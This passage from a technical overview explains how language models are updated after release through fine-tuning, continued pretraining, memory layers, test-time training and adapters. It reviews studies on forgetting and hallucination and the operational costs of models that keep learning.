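A developer can also update a model by training it on more text. Continued pretraining uses a large body of new text, such as a year of web pages, while fine-tuning uses a smaller, selected set of examples. Either can add far more information to the weights than knowledge editing can. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses information it learned earlier.

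### Unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it give wrong answers about facts it does know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and questions from Wikidata, such as where a town is. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, sampled many answers, and labelled the fact unknown if none were right. Then they fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size, varying the share of unknown facts in each.

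The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them in the training data had barely reduced its accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned all of them and did worse on other questions. Accuracy fell most when every training example contained an unknown fact. In that case, accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes.

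A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{\text{known examples learned}}{\text{all examples}} - 8.3\,\frac{\text{unknown examples learned}}{\text{all examples}}$$

If half the training examples contain facts the model doesn't already know, a model that learns only the known half scores about 40.6%, and one that learns all of them scores 36.4%. Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoids this loss, but neither helps a developer who wants to add those facts.

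*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that Lin and colleagues later found the same effect in long-form writing, as did Wu and colleagues in instruction data, where Wu's team checked individual claims. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible cause. After a model learns new facts, the names in the answers it learned become more probable, even in unrelated contexts.

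### Why new facts disturb old ones

Guy Kaplan (not the Kaplan who wrote about pretraining loss), Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, there was no such fall.

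The researchers considered three explanations. The model might have learned to answer whether or not it knew, it might have run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To test these, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. The first two explanations predict similar losses in both cases, so interference is the best explanation.

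The interference follows from the same lookup that editing methods use, in which a matrix *W* turns a subject's key *k* into an answer. To a first approximation, one training step on a new fact with answer *a* adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{new}}^T$$

where η is the learning rate, *u*ₐ is the direction that raises the score of answer *a*, and *ū* is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts. For an old fact, the score of any answer *y* therefore changes by

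$$\eta\; u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u}) \times (k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}})$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose the model scores "Italy" 3 points above "Greece" as Milan's country, and training on Bergadena shifts the scores for Bergadena by 5 points in favour of Greece. If the keys overlap by 0.7, Milan's scores shift by 3.5 points and the model places Milan in Greece. If they overlap by 0.1, the scores shift by only 0.5 points and the model still places Milan in Italy. ROME's formula includes a correction that protects common keys, but ordinary training does not.

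Kaplan and colleagues also tried names that were part realistic and part random. After 10,000 new facts, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, increasing with the names' similarity to real cities. The theory predicts this order but not the amounts. It also predicts that damage grows with the square root of the number of facts. Taken literally, the theory and the measured similarities imply that a million identifiers should do more harm than 10,000 realistic names, but they did less.

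### Ways to limit the damage

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new. Steps on the old data then counteract those that push Milan towards Greece. Another remedy is a small learning rate η, which reduces the disturbance proportionally but makes new facts take longer to learn. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a recipe by Ibrahim and colleagues that raises the learning rate at the start of each round of continued pretraining and replays a small amount of old text. It worked on a model with 10 billion parameters, with almost no loss of performance on the original data.

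LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts how training can change the weights, because each matrix it adds is the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, and a developer can remove the added matrices if the update goes wrong. But LoRA did little to protect old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy on those facts was between 78% and 84% with LoRA and three other methods of limiting changes to the weights, compared with 78% with ordinary fine-tuning.

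Self-distillation restrains the model's answers instead of its weights. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a copy and penalised later versions for departing from the copy's token probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the training text} + \lambda \times \text{difference from the copy's probabilities}$$

Accuracy on old facts then fell by only about 2 points, to 91%, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. The method also worked with ordinary instruction data, reducing the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. A developer who only wants to teach a format can train just the attention weights and freeze the rest. A model trained this way learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on old ones.

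#### Popular facts

Zhang and colleagues found that false updates did the most damage to facts with popular answers. They measured an answer's popularity by how many facts in their Wikipedia graph point to it. The share of each model's initially correct answers that became wrong ranged from 21% for Gemma 4 31B to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B. Updates to popular facts also tended to spread errors more widely, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B.

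The proposed remedy is a form of self-distillation that holds the model to its original answers on popular facts. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-9B, 100 prompts about such facts cut the share of connected facts that were damaged from 79.8% to 68.0%. Prompts about rare facts cut it to 71.6%, and random prompts to 74.7%. Choosing popular facts helps, but with about two-thirds of connected facts still damaged, the method is far from a solution. Results on another test set were erratic. With Gemma, prompts about popular facts lowered the damage from 9.3% to 6.2%, while random prompts raised it to 35.1%.

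Zhang and colleagues' updates trained only the attention matrices. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only those matrices had barely changed the model's facts. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high and up to 150 questions about each false fact, which may explain the difference. Freezing most of a model therefore doesn't guarantee that an update is safe. The updates also replaced true facts with false ones, so training on real news may do less damage.

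### Eleven years of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Jeffrey Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested continued pretraining over a much longer period. They split the Common Crawl archive into 114 releases from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the earliest release, then on each later release in turn. They compared this with training a new model from scratch about every two years, for a total of seven models.

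Within each round, the learning rate rose and then fell along a cosine curve. The best peak was one-thirtieth of the peak in the original training. Some runs also lowered the peak from one round to the next. To replay older text, the researchers either took half of each round's text from the new release and half from all the earlier ones, or took equal amounts from every release.

The table shows the loss on web text compared with a model trained from scratch on all the releases. Lower is better, and an extra loss of 0.08 means the model assigns each correct token a probability about 8% lower on average.

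| Method | Older releases | Current release | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 440 |
| New text only, falling peaks | 0.058 | −0.002 | 440 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 440 |
| Half replay, falling peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 | 440 |
| Equal shares | 0.001 | 0.044 | 440 |
| Matching the previous model's outputs | 0.082 | −0.011 | 440 |
| Retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 1,160 |

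One method drew half of each round's training text from older releases and lowered the peak learning rate from round to round. It performed nearly as well as periodic retraining from scratch on older text and better on current text, with 2.6 times less computation. Giving every release an equal share of the training text prevented forgetting but left too little room for new material, since the newest release supplied less than 1% of the text by the last round.

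Training the model to match the previous model's outputs, a form of self-distillation, did not help in Li and colleagues' experiments. Kaplan and colleagues adapted the same 2016 method and got a large benefit, but they were protecting a set of isolated facts during one round of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues had to preserve knowledge from 11 years of web text through 113 rounds, with settings chosen on the first ten releases. The success of self-distillation in small experiments may therefore not carry over to continued pretraining.

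Replay can also preserve outdated information. It improved predictions of answers to mathematics questions, where old material stays valid, but worsened predictions of documentation for PyTorch, a programming library that first appeared in 2016. All of these results are measures of loss. Li and colleagues found that accuracy tests were too noisy at this scale, so the results show that the models could predict old and new text but don't establish whether they could answer questions about it.

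### Gains and losses on news questions

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (September 2026), Öncel, Ali and colleagues measured answers directly. They trained six open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. For most of the models, the pages were collected from March 2024 to June 2025. One set contained 6 billion tokens of the best pages, and another contained 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly. The learning rate rose over the first 500 steps and then fell steadily to a tenth of its peak.

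The test questions came from daily news from before and after each model's cutoff. After training, five of the six models did better on both groups of questions. The average gains were 0.043 on newer events and 0.027 on older ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. OLMo 2 7B gained the most on newer events, 0.09. Every model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original score.

Further training also caused a good deal of forgetting, which those averages don't show. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that changed from wrong to right, then the percentage that changed from right to wrong.

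| Model | Older events, true or false | Newer events, true or false | Newer events, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 / 9.3 | 25.3 / 13.1 | 11.8 / 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 / 13.1 | 20.6 / 15.6 | 6.2 / 1.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 / 12.3 | 21.5 / 16.7 | 11.3 / 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 / 10.4 | 18.1 / 13.2 | 8.8 / 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 / 8.5 | 16.0 / 14.2 | 5.2 / 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 / 10.2 | 10.7 / 11.8 | 2.3 / 1.1 |

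Across 191 measurements with different models and settings, about six answers that had been correct became wrong for every ten extra correct answers. No setting gave large gains without large losses. Some of these changes may be noise, especially on true-or-false questions, where a model that guesses will often switch between right and wrong.

The models avoided a net loss on older events partly because the new data contained old material. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each crawl were new. The rest had been crawled before, so the training included replay without anyone deliberately adding it. A developer who trains only on this month's news wouldn't get that protection.

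It is less certain that the models learned the news itself. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the models' last training data, and five of the six models improved on those by similar margins. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised pages. A model can't have learned about events after its training ended, so part of the gain must come from better background knowledge or better handling of the questions. However, the advantage over the original models grew as the events became more recent, which suggests that some of it came from new facts.

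The 6-billion-token set did about as well as the larger one for two of the three models compared, and improvement levelled off within the first third of training. LoRA matched full training when its rank was at least 128, eight times the rank in the example above, and it saved memory but not time. The best learning rate for news questions was about 3 × 10⁻⁵. General test scores kept rising at learning rates high enough to damage factual recall, so a developer who tunes only for general ability may pick too high a rate.

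### Twenty facts, one after another

A company may need to teach a model one new fact this week and another the next. O'Neill and colleagues tested this kind of sequential updating by training Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA of rank 16 and merged it into the weights before training the next.

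Researchers compared two ways of teaching a model a new fact. Repeated-statement training used the same sentence in two formats. Varied-example training used 24 different texts, including rewordings, questions with answers, short scenarios showing the fact's consequences, and contrasts with common knowledge. The researchers then tested whether the model could use the fact to answer new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to answer that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted a reply that only stated the fact.

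Right after learning one fact from repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. They could recite the fact but often could not apply it. When models learned from varied examples instead, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Training on repeated statements for eight times as many steps did not close the gap. Training on varied questions that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact reduced it to 5.4 points, so models did not need to see worked applications for the gap to shrink.

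After training on the twentieth fact, strict accuracy on the first 19 was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. The researchers also tried distillation, in which the model learns to answer as an earlier version does when that version has the fact in its prompt. Accuracy was 13% when the earlier version wrote the training answers. When the model being trained wrote the answers and the earlier version supplied token probabilities for them, accuracy was 27% or 31%, depending on how the researchers measured the difference between the two models. Forcing successive LoRA updates to use more separate directions made no clear difference.

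#### Later lessons decide what survives

Training on varied examples might work because it stores a new fact more firmly or because it does less harm to facts the model has already learned. To test these explanations separately, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the training method for the first fact and for the later ten. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after the model had been taught all eleven.

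| First fact taught with | Later facts: repeated statements (%) | Later facts: varied examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 points on average, with a 95% interval of 28.9 to 46.3. Using them for the first fact changed retention by −2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A developer therefore can't protect a fact just by using varied examples to teach it, because a later update without varied examples can still make it unusable.

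Varied examples may help retention partly because they change the weights less. As O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. They did not control for this difference. The facts were also all invented, and most contradicted what the model had already learned.

#### Traces of forgotten facts

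Facts that the model could no longer use remained partly in its weights. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the final model failed every question about a fact it had learned, but a statement of that fact kept a median 69% of its gain in log-probability from training. For example, a statement that rose from −40 to −10 during training would still be at about −19 at the end. In these cases, 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from facts taught later, so the new facts seem to have displaced the old ones as answers without erasing them.

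Hou and colleagues describe a similar result by Zheng and colleagues, who call it spurious forgetting. Part of the apparent loss of knowledge is a recoverable loss of the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the forgotten facts in their study were recoverable, and the probability of a single sentence is only indirect evidence.

Even the better method damaged the model. After the model was taught 20 facts with varied examples, its average score on a small set of general questions, including school mathematics, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. That is a very large loss for 20 facts, especially since the model could use fewer than half of the earlier ones.

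### Monthly changes in Wikipedia

An update can fail by damaging facts that should stay the same or by leaving the old answer in place when a fact has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, calls the second failure "catastrophic memorizing" and tests for both. The researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of the three updates had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing, and another 50 test facts stayed the same throughout.

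Eight methods were tested on one model, Qwen3-8B. GEPA and the ACE playbook change only the prompt. Four methods change the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT (a form of self-distillation), GRPO (reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers) and SDPO (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers). Cartridges compresses text into a small added memory, and in-place test-time training changes the weights temporarily. These last two methods barely affected the results.

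GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 on the first update and 0.24 on the third, where 1 is perfect, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It rewrites the prompt to raise its score on changed facts and is given no stable facts, so nothing stops the rewrites from lowering its score on those. SDFT's score on stable facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15, and it learned the changes poorly. GRPO ended 1.6 points above the untrained model on average, with a best gain of 6.2 points on the second update, and did not get better on changed facts by getting worse on stable ones.

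The results differed when the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers and filtered out the many Wikipedia edits that only change formatting. SDFT no longer damaged stable facts. Ordinary fine-tuning also left them intact, but neither method learned the changes. GRPO and SDPO each scored about 0.22 on the last update, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

The evidence for GRPO is weak because, with 50 questions and scores around 0.2, chance alone could easily move a result by 5 or 6 points. The fine-tuning methods also used little training, with only one pass through the 500 facts per update, in about 16 steps. Gekhman and colleagues' model needed many passes to learn unknown facts, and O'Neill and colleagues used 24 steps for each fact. The Berkeley researchers warn that larger models or models that reason before answering may behave differently, and that their results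 are not a definitive ranking.

### When training beats the context window

For a single fact that a system can find, putting the fact in the context window works better than training on it. After all 20 updates, O'Neill and colleagues' model correctly answered about 46% of the questions that required it to apply an earlier fact or combine it with other knowledge. When they put the relevant fact in the same model's prompt, it answered 77.4% of such questions correctly. That comparison assumes a perfect search, but the updates had also damaged the model. Before any updates, it answered 83.3% of similar questions correctly with the fact in its prompt.

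Placing the fact in the context also makes it easy to correct. If Martin Doyle leaves Orrin Pumps, someone can replace one document. A second round of training would have to override both names, "Joan Pike" and "Martin Doyle", and could make the model's answers about other companies less accurate.

Continued pretraining works better than retrieval when useful knowledge is spread over more text than a search can select. For example, an engineer may ask a question that depends on the vocabulary, methods and assumptions of a whole field, and no single passage contains the answer. Öncel and colleagues found gains on events after their training data, which is consistent with this. Continued pretraining also helps a model interpret what it retrieves. In the StreamingQA test, a system with a current index still did worse when its language model was out of date.

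Whether further training saves computation compared with retrieval also depends on the number of questions. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading text in the context window, so one pass over 6 billion tokens takes about as much computation as reading 18 billion. That is equivalent to reading 2,000 tokens of fetched text for each of 9 million questions. A popular service could receive that many questions quickly, while a small company's internal assistant might never do so. Training saves computation only if the trained model can answer without the fetched text, which is doubtful given the results on individual facts.

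A device that works offline or must respond very quickly may be unable to run a search. Training is a reasonable way to give such a device a large body of facts that seldom change, since LoRA handled about 100,000 updates in WikiBigEdit before its advantage disappeared. The developer should use varied examples for every update, replay old text and test the model on unrelated facts before release. Facts that change often, such as officeholders, prices and deadlines, should still be kept in documents that the system can replace.

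## Models designed to keep learning after release

Ordinary further training changes weights that many facts share, so learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. Some researchers have therefore designed models with a part set aside for new information. Some of these designs keep it only until the end of a document, while others keep it permanently.

### A memory with separate slots

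In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) use a model with a memory layer in place of one feed-forward network. The layer is a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer makes four lookups, each of which finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the token and adds up their values, giving better matches more weight. Unrelated facts therefore mostly use different slots.

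Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and training them on a new fact would do harm. The method trains only the slots that the new text uses much more than ordinary text does. It scores each slot with TF-IDF, a formula from document search:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{uses of the slot in the new batch}}{\text{all slot uses in the new batch}} \times \ln \frac{B+1}{b+1}$$

*B* is the number of background batches (1,000 batches of ordinary web text), and *b* is the number of those that use the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 0.4% of the uses in a batch about Orrin Pumps. All 1,000 background batches use the first slot, so its score is 0.004 × ln(1,001/1,001), which is zero. Nine use the second, so its score is 0.004 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.018. Training changes only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots.

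The researchers taught 1,000 quiz facts, one after another, to models with 1.3 billion parameters. Scores on a different set of questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, which taught the new facts at least as well. These results used the best training algorithm for each method, but the sparse method still caused less forgetting when all three used the same one. Choosing slots only by how often the model used them on the new text, without comparing that with their use on the background text, caused more forgetting.

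This is good evidence that separate storage reduces interference. However, the experiment used only a thousand facts, compared with half a million in WikiBigEdit, and did not test whether a new fact could replace an old one, as "Martin Doyle" must replace "Joan Pike". The method also requires a model with a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding such layers to existing models, again with little forgetting.

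### Weights that change during reading

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights as it processes text. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when researchers distinguished "slow" weights, which stay fixed after training, from "fast" weights, which record the current text. The basic rule is one small training step for each piece of text:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \, \nabla L\big(f_W(k),\, v\big)$$

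Here *W* stands for the fast weights, η is the learning rate, and *L* measures how far the fast weights are from returning the value *v* for the key *k*.

*Titans* (2025) applies this to a small added network that serves as long-term memory. Surprising text changes the memory more because it produces a larger error. After a hundred pages that name Pike, another would barely change the memory, while the announcement of Doyle's appointment would change it much more. The model can use the memory as extra context, as a layer or as a separate branch. Titans outperformed transformers with the same context window and handled texts of more than two million tokens. But *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, found that updating the memory was not enough for meaningful learning when the rest of the model stayed frozen, so an engineer can't simply attach such a memory to a finished model.

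Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, avoid adding a network. They reuse the last matrix of the existing feed-forward networks, the same matrix that ROME edits. After each chunk of text, typically 512 or 1,024 tokens, the program updates it by

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \sum_t v_t k_t^T$$

where *k*ₜ is the key at token *t* and *v*ₜ is a value computed from the embeddings of nearby tokens, including the ones that follow. The other weights stay fixed. If a manual contains "valve code 7731", the update links the key for "code" to "7731", and when a similar key comes up later, the model's output shifts towards that number. Earlier methods used the current token itself as the value. Feng and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this hardly raises the score of the correct next token, whereas their choice does.

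They added the method to Qwen3-4B and trained it on about 35 billion more tokens. A comparison model had the same extra training without the method. The table shows scores on RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts.

| Length of text (tokens) | Without updates (%) | With updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| 32,000 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| 64,000 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
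| 128,000 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| 256,000 | 41.7 | 43.9 |

At 64,000 tokens, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 2.1 points and a Qwen model with 14 billion gained 2.7. These are modest improvements in reading long texts. The model gains no lasting memory, because the program resets the matrix to its original state at the end of each document. A model that has read about Doyle's appointment in one document will name Pike again in the next.

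### Documents as add-ons

A developer can also turn each document into a small trained component and load it when needed, mainly to save computation. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* that text in the context window takes up space and that the model has to process it again each time.

When a transformer reads a text, its attention layers store a key and a value for every token. *Cartridges* (2025) replaces this store with a much shorter set of trained vectors and leaves the model's weights frozen. The model first writes questions and answers about the document. Some prompts ask for a question about a single detail, and others for one that combines the document with outside knowledge, such as the name of a chief executive's spouse. Training then adjusts the vectors until the model gives nearly the same token probabilities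 with them as with the whole document in its context. Cartridges matched the quality of answers based on the full text while using 38.6 times less memory, and the system could process 26.4 times as much text per second.

*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) trains a separate LoRA adapter for each document, using the original text, rewritten versions of it, and questions and answers about it. The base model stays frozen. When a user asks a question, a search selects documents as usual, but the program merges their adapters into the weights for that one answer instead of putting their text into the context.

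Storage is a serious problem. A rank-2 adapter for the feed-forward matrices of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters would take about 7 megabytes. Adapters for the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues indexed would take about 150 terabytes, compared with 65 gigabytes for the passages' embeddings. A variant called DyPRAG avoids storing the adapters by training a second network to produce one from a document on demand. In tests reported in *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025), this worked less well than training an adapter for each document, possibly because the second network receives only a single vector representing the whole text.

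An adapter can also mix current and outdated information when a document grows over time. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes generating one adapter from the old text and another from the full text with the update, then combining them:

$$\Delta W = \alpha\, \Delta W_{\text{full}} + \beta\,(\Delta W_{\text{full}} - \Delta W_{\text{old}})$$

For Orrin's company history, the difference between the two adapters would mostly reflect Doyle's appointment. A larger β therefore strengthens the new information, while the first term keeps the background.

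### Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, in which a model alternates between an active phase, when it takes in text, and a sleep phase, when it takes in little or nothing new and moves recent information into longer-lasting weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the work to a wider audience in October 2026. The design builds on Nested Learning, a 2025 idea from Google that treats a model as a set of smaller learning problems running at different speeds. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) gives an overview.

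#### The active phase

The architecture, called Hope, has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Each block collects corrections, typically based on the next-token loss on the incoming text, and applies them at the end of its interval. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but overwrite what they have learned sooner.

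#### Consolidation

Before a fast block changes, the model copies what the block holds into the next slower one:

1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small "expert", a pair of thin matrices like those in LoRA, to the slower block. It trains only this expert, so that the model with the pending change behaves like the model without it.
3. It applies the change, clears any experts that earlier sleep phases added to the fast block, and switches on the new expert.

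The model's earlier state acts as the teacher and its new state as the student. One training signal compares their token probabilities, partly on text that the student itself writes. The other is a reward. The student receives the beginning of a text by the teacher, continues it, and earns

$$\text{reward} = \gamma \times \text{same meaning} + (1-\gamma)\left(1 - \frac{\text{edits needed}}{\text{length of the longer text}}\right)$$

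A separate frozen model scores "same meaning" as 1 or 0, and the second term drops to zero if the texts differ too much. If the teacher wrote "Doyle took over in March" and the student writes "Doyle took over in May", one word in five differs, so the second term is 0.8. The meaning has changed, so "same meaning" is 0. With γ at 0.5, the reward is 0.4.

Since the old weights stay frozen while the expert trains, new information should interfere less with old. But every sleep phase needs more parameters. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building them in from the start and unlocking them gradually, so a given model will eventually run out of them.

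#### Dreaming

In the second part of sleep, the model writes practice texts about recent material, activating a randomly chosen expert as it writes to bring in unrelated knowledge. The program keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. A text earns a reward of 1 if the copy trained on it then does better on a test of the material, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to write texts like the successful ones. This method extends SEAL, an MIT system in which a model generates its own training data and works out how best to learn from it, according to MIT News.

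#### Results

The experiments used models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the test closest to the problem of outdated knowledge, models learned from Wikipedia passages and then answered questions without seeing the passages.

| Method | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
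| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain comes from dreaming, which the framework largely takes from SEAL. After 200 passages, the framework leads SEAL by 3 points, but with 974 questions, chance could account for much of that. More than half the answers were still wrong.

Other leads are also small. On visual reasoning puzzles, sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, a difference of three attempts out of 40 (eight puzzles with five attempts each). On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Qwen3-8B scored 79.2% with sleep and 76.6% with the best alternative, a gap of less than one problem. Without the added parameters, sleep scored 78.2%, so this test gives little support to the idea that a model needs to grow. Sleep took four times as long per training step as ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning needed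 about four times as long to reach the same mathematics scores.

The evidence on forgetting is stronger, though it comes from a sequence of only two languages. Models learned to translate from Manchu and then Kalamang, neither of which they had seen in training. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of its gains when it learned both in turn. Hope with three consolidation stages nearly matched its scores from learning each language separately. Cartridges and ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the context-only model on at least one of the languages.

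On BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts, Hope also scored almost perfectly at up to 10 million tokens, while Titans' scores fell sharply after about a million. Both had trained on examples from BABILong, and all the small models did much worse without that training. None of these tests required a model to replace an answer that had changed, so they don't show whether a sleeping model would stop answering "Joan Pike".

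### Does a model need to learn in its weights?

Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so anything an agent learns is an approximation that needs constant updating. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that models lack "basic learning capabilities" and that this makes them less productive at work, although he expects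 superintelligence by 2030.

Sutton and Javed give a good reason to keep updating a system, but search results and notes can also supply updates. The best evidence that these are not enough is Continual Learning Bench, where agents with notes or a full history learned much less from experience than they could have. Facts are also easier to write down than skills. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today, but doubt it would help an agent become a better programmer through practice.

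Some developers are instead improving the text that an agent keeps. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also uses the word "dreaming", but for a process that organises Claude's stored memories and corrects mistakes in them. Hou and colleagues describe a wider shift in research, from updating weights towards memory, reusable skills and rules kept outside the model. Search agents have improved quickly even with fixed weights, as their BrowseComp scores showed. Frequent releases also keep the knowledge in the weights fairly recent.

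For facts that change, the evidence clearly favors search and notes over weight updates. O'Neill and colleagues' model used a fact far more reliably when it was in the prompt than after training on it, and in the eight-method comparison on Wikipedia changes, no method of updating the weights did well. It is not yet known which approach is better for skills. A fair test would give the same model months of real work, once with notes and once with weight updates, at equal cost.

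The two approaches can also work together. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes systems that keep records in external stores, where people can inspect them, and update weights only for stable skills. *Cortex* (2026) suggests training a shared model centrally, then having it learn separately for particular users and professions. It adds that models may need another way to learn from experience that text cannot convey.

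### Running a model that changes

After an update, earlier tests may no longer apply. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification", not computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and customers' own tests all refer to the exact weights that the developer released. The paper proposes a form of training that leaves the released file unchanged, but the updated model still gives different answers, as intended, and the old tests did not cover them.

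Gradual damage is hard to detect. Suppose a model updates every night and loses 0.1% of its remaining correct answers each time. A test of 1,000 questions cannot reliably detect such a small change, but after a year the model has lost about 31% of its original correct answers. A developer therefore needs to compare each version with the original release as well as with the previous night's model.

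A bad update is easy to undo when it is stored in a separate file, because a developer can delete the cartridge or adapter for the mistaken document. In-place test-time training resets itself. Undoing an update is much harder when later ones build on it. If a model learns a false directory entry on Monday and trains on other texts until Friday, subtracting Monday's change will not produce the model that would have existed without the error, because the later updates started from the altered weights. The safe method is to restore Sunday's copy and repeat the week's training without the false entry, which requires keeping every copy and every text. *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that memory in the weights is often less transparent than an external store and harder to edit safely, so a developer may not find out which text caused the error.

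Privacy is another reason to keep updates separate. If one set of weights learns from all customers, it may reveal Orrin's unpublished prices to a competitor. Removing the prices later is difficult because a model can still hold a fact after an edit has replaced it, as Holmov and colleagues showed. Giving each customer a separate adapter keeps their data apart and lets a developer honour a deletion request by deleting the adapter, but the model then can't use what it learns from one customer to help another.

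Separate adapters also make a service more complicated to run. Providers save money by processing many users' requests together with the same weights. Adapters of 7 megabytes each for ten million users would take up 70 terabytes. That is affordable on disk, but the server has to load the right adapter for every request. Support staff investigating a wrong answer need the exact version that user had that day. A published cutoff date also does not describe what such a model has learned. Forrester (2026), in *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, warns that the cutoff would become a schedule that outsiders cannot see.

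A developer who replaces the base model also has to retrain every adapter, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with. Notes and documents are plain text, so the new model can read them immediately.
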